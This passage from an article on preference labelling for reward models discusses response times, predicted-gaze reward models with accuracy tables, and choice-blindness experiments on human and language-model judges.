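If the drift is the difference in value multiplied by how easily the judge can detect it, three different situations can produce the same labels:

| Situation | Difference in value | Ease of detection | Threshold $a$ | Share choosing the better answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair, patient judge | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 3.9 seconds |
| Hidden difference, patient judge | 2 | 0.05 | 2 | 60% | 3.9 seconds |
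| Visible difference, hasty judge | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 1.0 second |

Response time identifies hasty judges, whom the developer can then ask to slow down. It doesn't distinguish between the first two rows, because the drift and the label depend on the same product of value and attention. In the experiment with the bars, the whole difference was visible on the screen, so the data can't show what happens when people lack the knowledge to see a difference.

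Xing also found that each additional second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it. This was almost as large as the increase when the bar was one full step closer to the target angle. As with the snacks, people may have done some of that looking after they had decided.

### Reward models with predicted gaze

Few preference datasets include recordings of the judges' eye movements, so some researchers have used predictions instead. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) predicted how long a reader would spend on each word of a chatbot's answer, using networks trained on eye movement recordings of people reading other texts. They gave these predictions to a reward model along with the answer.

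Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) refined the method in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. Readers of English take in about 14 or 15 letters to the right of the point they are looking at, but only three or four to the left. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over the neighboring words, and let training determine how far to spread it in each direction.

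The table shows held-out accuracy for reward models built on Llama 3 8B. The first two columns of results are from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' best setting for each dataset, and the last two are from Lee and colleagues.

| Dataset | Text only | With predicted gaze | Predicted gaze, word by word | Predicted gaze, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 65.5% | 71.5% | 69.2% | 74.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 53.3% | 62.4% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
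| UltraFeedback | Not tested | Not tested | 65.7% | 74.2% |

The gains look real, although the first study's test sets were small, at 416 and 364 pairs. All six ways of adding predicted gaze to this model improved on text alone in both datasets. But these results used only gaze predicted from the text, which can't contain information about what a particular judge looked at or missed.

More likely, the predicted reading times help by passing on general knowledge about which words readers find difficult or informative. The reward models in the first study had only about 6,000 training pairs each, too few to learn much of this for themselves. Results on UltraFeedback support this explanation. A language model supplied its ratings, so no human attention had influenced the labels, yet spreading out the predicted gaze still improved accuracy by more than eight points.

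The resemblance to human vision may not matter much either. When Lee and colleagues spread the reading times equally in both directions, accuracy on OASST1 was 74.2%, almost the same as with the uneven spread. On HelpSteer2, training produced a wider spread to the left, the opposite of the pattern in people reading English.

### How well people know their own reasons

Several methods for collecting reasons depend on asking people directly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts two well-known experiments that cast doubt on the answers. In one, reported by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings favored the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences in the stockings that did not exist.

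In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the faces and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

In later studies, the effect seems weaker for opinions people care about. When researchers reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and half of the reversals. Measurements of pupil size also suggest that some people register a swap without mentioning it. But the false feedback can change what people prefer. Those who accepted a swapped face tended to favor it in later choices.

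Wu tested whether the same thing happens with AI outputs. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. Language models sorted the written reasons by which answer they described, with a manual check:

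| Reason given after a swap | Share of 200 |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Described the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either answer | 35.5% |

One worker had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The worker praised that answer for "specific and accurate information" about how bright the object was.

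People's reasons look better in the table than the headline figure of 91% unnoticed swaps suggests. Excluding vague reasons and objections, 62% of the reasons described the answer the person had actually chosen, even though the screen showed a different one. Many people evidently remembered something about their choice. This resembles Nartker and colleagues' finding that people who deny noticing a shape can still guess where it was.

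The experiment shows that people can give a plausible reason without consulting the one that led to their choice. The reasons workers gave after unnoticed swaps were about as long as the others and took about as long to write. In ordinary labeling, without swaps, an invented reason would describe the answer the worker actually chose and look just like a remembered one. The experiment doesn't show that the labels were wrong, since the workers had chosen before the swap.

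Replacing people with AI judges doesn't clearly solve this. Wu told 15 language models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 52% of the time when its first reply had contained only its choice, up from 1.5% when the reply had included its reasoning. This suggests that it had been catching the error by rereading its reasons rather than by reconsidering the answers.

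### Which features each measurement bears on

Gaze could provide the best evidence of which features a judge noticed if researchers recorded which words the judge read, although it is better for ruling features out than for confirming that the judge noticed them. A judge who never looked near a paragraph can't have noticed the mistake in it, but one who read the paragraph may still have missed the mistake, as the radiologists missed the gorilla when they looked straight at it. Most of these studies measured the total time spent on each answer, which doesn't show which features the judge noticed.

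Response time and switching between options are evidence of how hard the judge found the choice. This difficulty can suggest whether the decisive features, taken together, clearly favored one answer, but not which features they were.

A stated reason usually names a feature that the judge noticed, at least by the time they gave the reason. It is weaker evidence that the feature was decisive, because people leave out influences such as an answer's position and sometimes come up with reasons after deciding. Reasons do carry some information, since those in Movva and colleagues' data matched the pair's features more often than chance. A reason may be most useful as a hypothesis to test. If a judge rejects an answer because it gets a date wrong, the developer can correct the date and show the pair to similar judges. If those judges reject the corrected answer just as often, the date probably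 wasn't decisive, unless some other fault would have been enough on its own.

Gaze, response time and stated reasons cannot establish that a feature is reward-relevant, because they record how someone judged with the knowledge and time they had. To find out whether the feature is relevant, a developer has to supply the missing knowledge or time, for example by giving the judge a source to check or an expert's explanation, and then ask them to choose again.
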